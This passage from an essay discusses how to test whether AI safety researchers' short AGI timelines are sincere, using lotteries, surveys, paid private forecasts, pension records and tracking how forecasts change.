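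To tell sincere beliefs from incentive-driven ones, someone would have to change the incentive and see whether the beliefs change. Some science funders already use lotteries to choose among applicants of similar quality. If an AI safety funder did the same, it could ask winners and losers for confidential forecasts a year later. The two groups would have started with similar views, so if the winners gave earlier dates for AGI, the grants would be the cause. But the winners would also have spent a year working on AI, and might have learned something that made them expect AGI sooner. Comparing them with people who won grants for AI research that didn't depend on short timelines would help separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of the work.

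Resignations are a less reliable substitute. If a researcher gives later dates after leaving the field, her old job may have influenced her earlier forecast, or she may have left because she had already begun to doubt it.

### Who gets counted

Most known cases of people changing their lives because of AI were found by someone looking for them. A journalist writing about people who have stopped saving for retirement would leave out a researcher who still pays in 8% of her salary every month. In the post, Yanni explicitly asked to hear mostly from people who thought AGI was coming soon and had made noteworthy changes to their lives, and expressed little interest in their careers or donations. Yet career and donation decisions may be the ones that a safety researcher's timeline affects most.

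Selection can make a rare response look common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 people with short timelines see such a question and that 30 of them have made a drastic change. If half of those 30 answer and 5% of the other 270 do, the thread will have 15 answers from people who changed their lives and 13 or 14 from people who didn't. A reader would think that more than half of people with short timelines had changed their lives, when only a tenth had.

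A survey of safety researchers could correct this, but there appears to be none that asks about both their timelines and their saving, borrowing or children. The same seems to be true of effective altruists. The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey had about 1,850 respondents, but the findings Ballan summarises in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* are about the causes they favour, not their own finances. Readers of AI safety forums have answered voluntary polls about both their children and their AI timelines. But most of them don't work on AI, and an average across all respondents can't show whether those with the shortest timelines have fewer children.

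AE Studio, a technology company that works on alignment, came closest in 2024 with a survey of about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who didn't do technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two forums. The invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers*, promised anonymity and a $40 donation to a safety organisation for each completed form. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

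AE Studio asked people about their backgrounds, personalities and opinions of their field. Its questions included standard measures of risk-taking and of how much people discount delayed rewards, two of the traits that make savings hard to interpret. If it had also asked about pensions, it could have checked whether researchers who expected AGI soon saved less than equally patient colleagues who didn't.

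The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly thought that their colleagues did. If they had copied what they took to be the group's opinion, they would have reported shorter timelines. This is evidence against conformity, one kind of incentive-driven belief, at least among people willing to answer the survey. But it also suggests that the opinions people heard in public were more extreme than the average private one. People with the shortest timelines may write and speak more than others, or people with longer ones may keep quiet or exaggerate how soon they expect AGI. AE Studio found a similar mistake among effective altruists, who overestimated how promising others in the movement considered work on AI risk.

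The anonymous answers can't show which of these happened, because nobody compared them with what the same people had said in public. Respondents also had no financial reason to be accurate, since the donation was the same whatever they answered.

Timelines have shortened since then. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on threats to humanity's survival. It defined AGI as AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. In February, the median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and only 22% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

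Most of these leaders therefore never made the kind of claim critics want to test. A 25% risk spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.4% a year. If all of that risk fell in the next twenty years, the annual figure would be 1.4%, which would still have only a modest effect on a sensible person's pension saving.

The 59 may not represent the field either. One commenter thought the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of views, and guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and extinction risk. One organiser agreed about the selection but thought it affected the answers less than the commenter implied. Another reader pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety.

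### Paying for private forecasts

An experimenter could test for exaggeration by paying researchers for accurate forecasts that nobody else would see, then comparing those forecasts with what the same researchers say in public. For a forecast of whether AI will pass some milestone within a year, the experimenter could promise each researcher $1,000 minus $1,000 × (*o* − *f*)², where *f* is her forecast and *o* is 1 if the milestone is reached and 0 if it isn't. A researcher who believes the chance is 20% but publicly says 50% would expect $840 for reporting 20% and $750 for repeating her public figure, so she would have a financial reason to report her real belief and no audience to exaggerate for.

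If researchers gave much lower probabilities in private than in public, that would be good evidence that their public claims were performative. If they gave the same probabilities, pretence would be unlikely, provided they trusted the experimenter to keep their answers secret, because a researcher who feared a leak might give up $90 to protect her reputation.

The method can't show whether a researcher has persuaded herself of a belief because it benefits her, since she will give the same figure whatever sum is offered. Like an ordinary bet, it is also unsuitable for questions about extinction. The experimenter would have to ask about earlier events that the researcher thinks would make extinction more likely, and she could answer honestly about those while still exaggerating the danger of extinction. Her answers also wouldn't show whether she acts on her beliefs.

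### Pension records with a comparison group

Pension providers already know who contributes and how much. If they released anonymised records, economists could compare safety researchers with engineers of the same age and salary in the same employer's scheme who don't work on safety. The economists wouldn't have to rely on self-reports, and few researchers would have chosen their contributions for show, since they made those choices before they knew of any study.

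The main difficulty is that most safety researchers may not have very short timelines. Suppose 15% of ordinary engineers don't contribute, and the same is true of 40% of safety researchers with short timelines and 15% of other safety researchers. If 22% of safety researchers have short timelines, then 20.5% of all safety researchers don't contribute. A study would need about 760 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between engineers and safety researchers, and there are probably fewer safety researchers than that. If the study could link each record to the person's own forecast, it could compare researchers with short timelines directly with the others and would need only about 50 in each group.

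Linking the records requires consent, and people whose pensions don't match their public statements have a reason to refuse. In such a small field, an age, a salary and an employer may also identify someone, so the economists could publish only totals.

A clear difference between the groups would show that at least some researchers act on their expectations. It wouldn't show whether they expected extinction or abundance, or whether they had good reasons for either expectation. If there were no difference, the researchers might not believe their stated timelines, or they might believe them and still save for retirement to get their employer's matching contributions.

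### Before and after a change of forecast

Economists could also track the same people's finances as their forecasts change, using the approach suggested earlier for births. They would check each person's pension contributions, debts and long-term commitments against official documents.

Forecasts change often enough to make this practical. In a comment on the February survey, Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, which is about 4% a year if the risk is constant. By November he put the chance of AI ending normal life within a year at "maybe 20%". The events are not quite the same, but if he meant both figures, his estimate of the yearly danger may have risen almost fivefold.

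Such a study could separate people who act on their forecasts from people who don't. It would be less good at showing why someone's behaviour changed, since a promotion, a new baby or a fall in share prices might come in the same month as an alarming new AI model. Following many people whose forecasts changed at different times would reduce this problem. The study still couldn't distinguish honest belief from belief shaped by incentives, because people with either kind would change their behaviour when their forecasts changed.

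The best test of sincerity would be whether researchers change their behaviour when their forecasts move later. A researcher who publicly stops saving when her timeline shortens may win admiration, but she has no such incentive to quietly start again when it lengthens. If she believed both forecasts and acted on them, she should start again anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back in 2025, and their pension statements from that year would show whether either of them then saved more.
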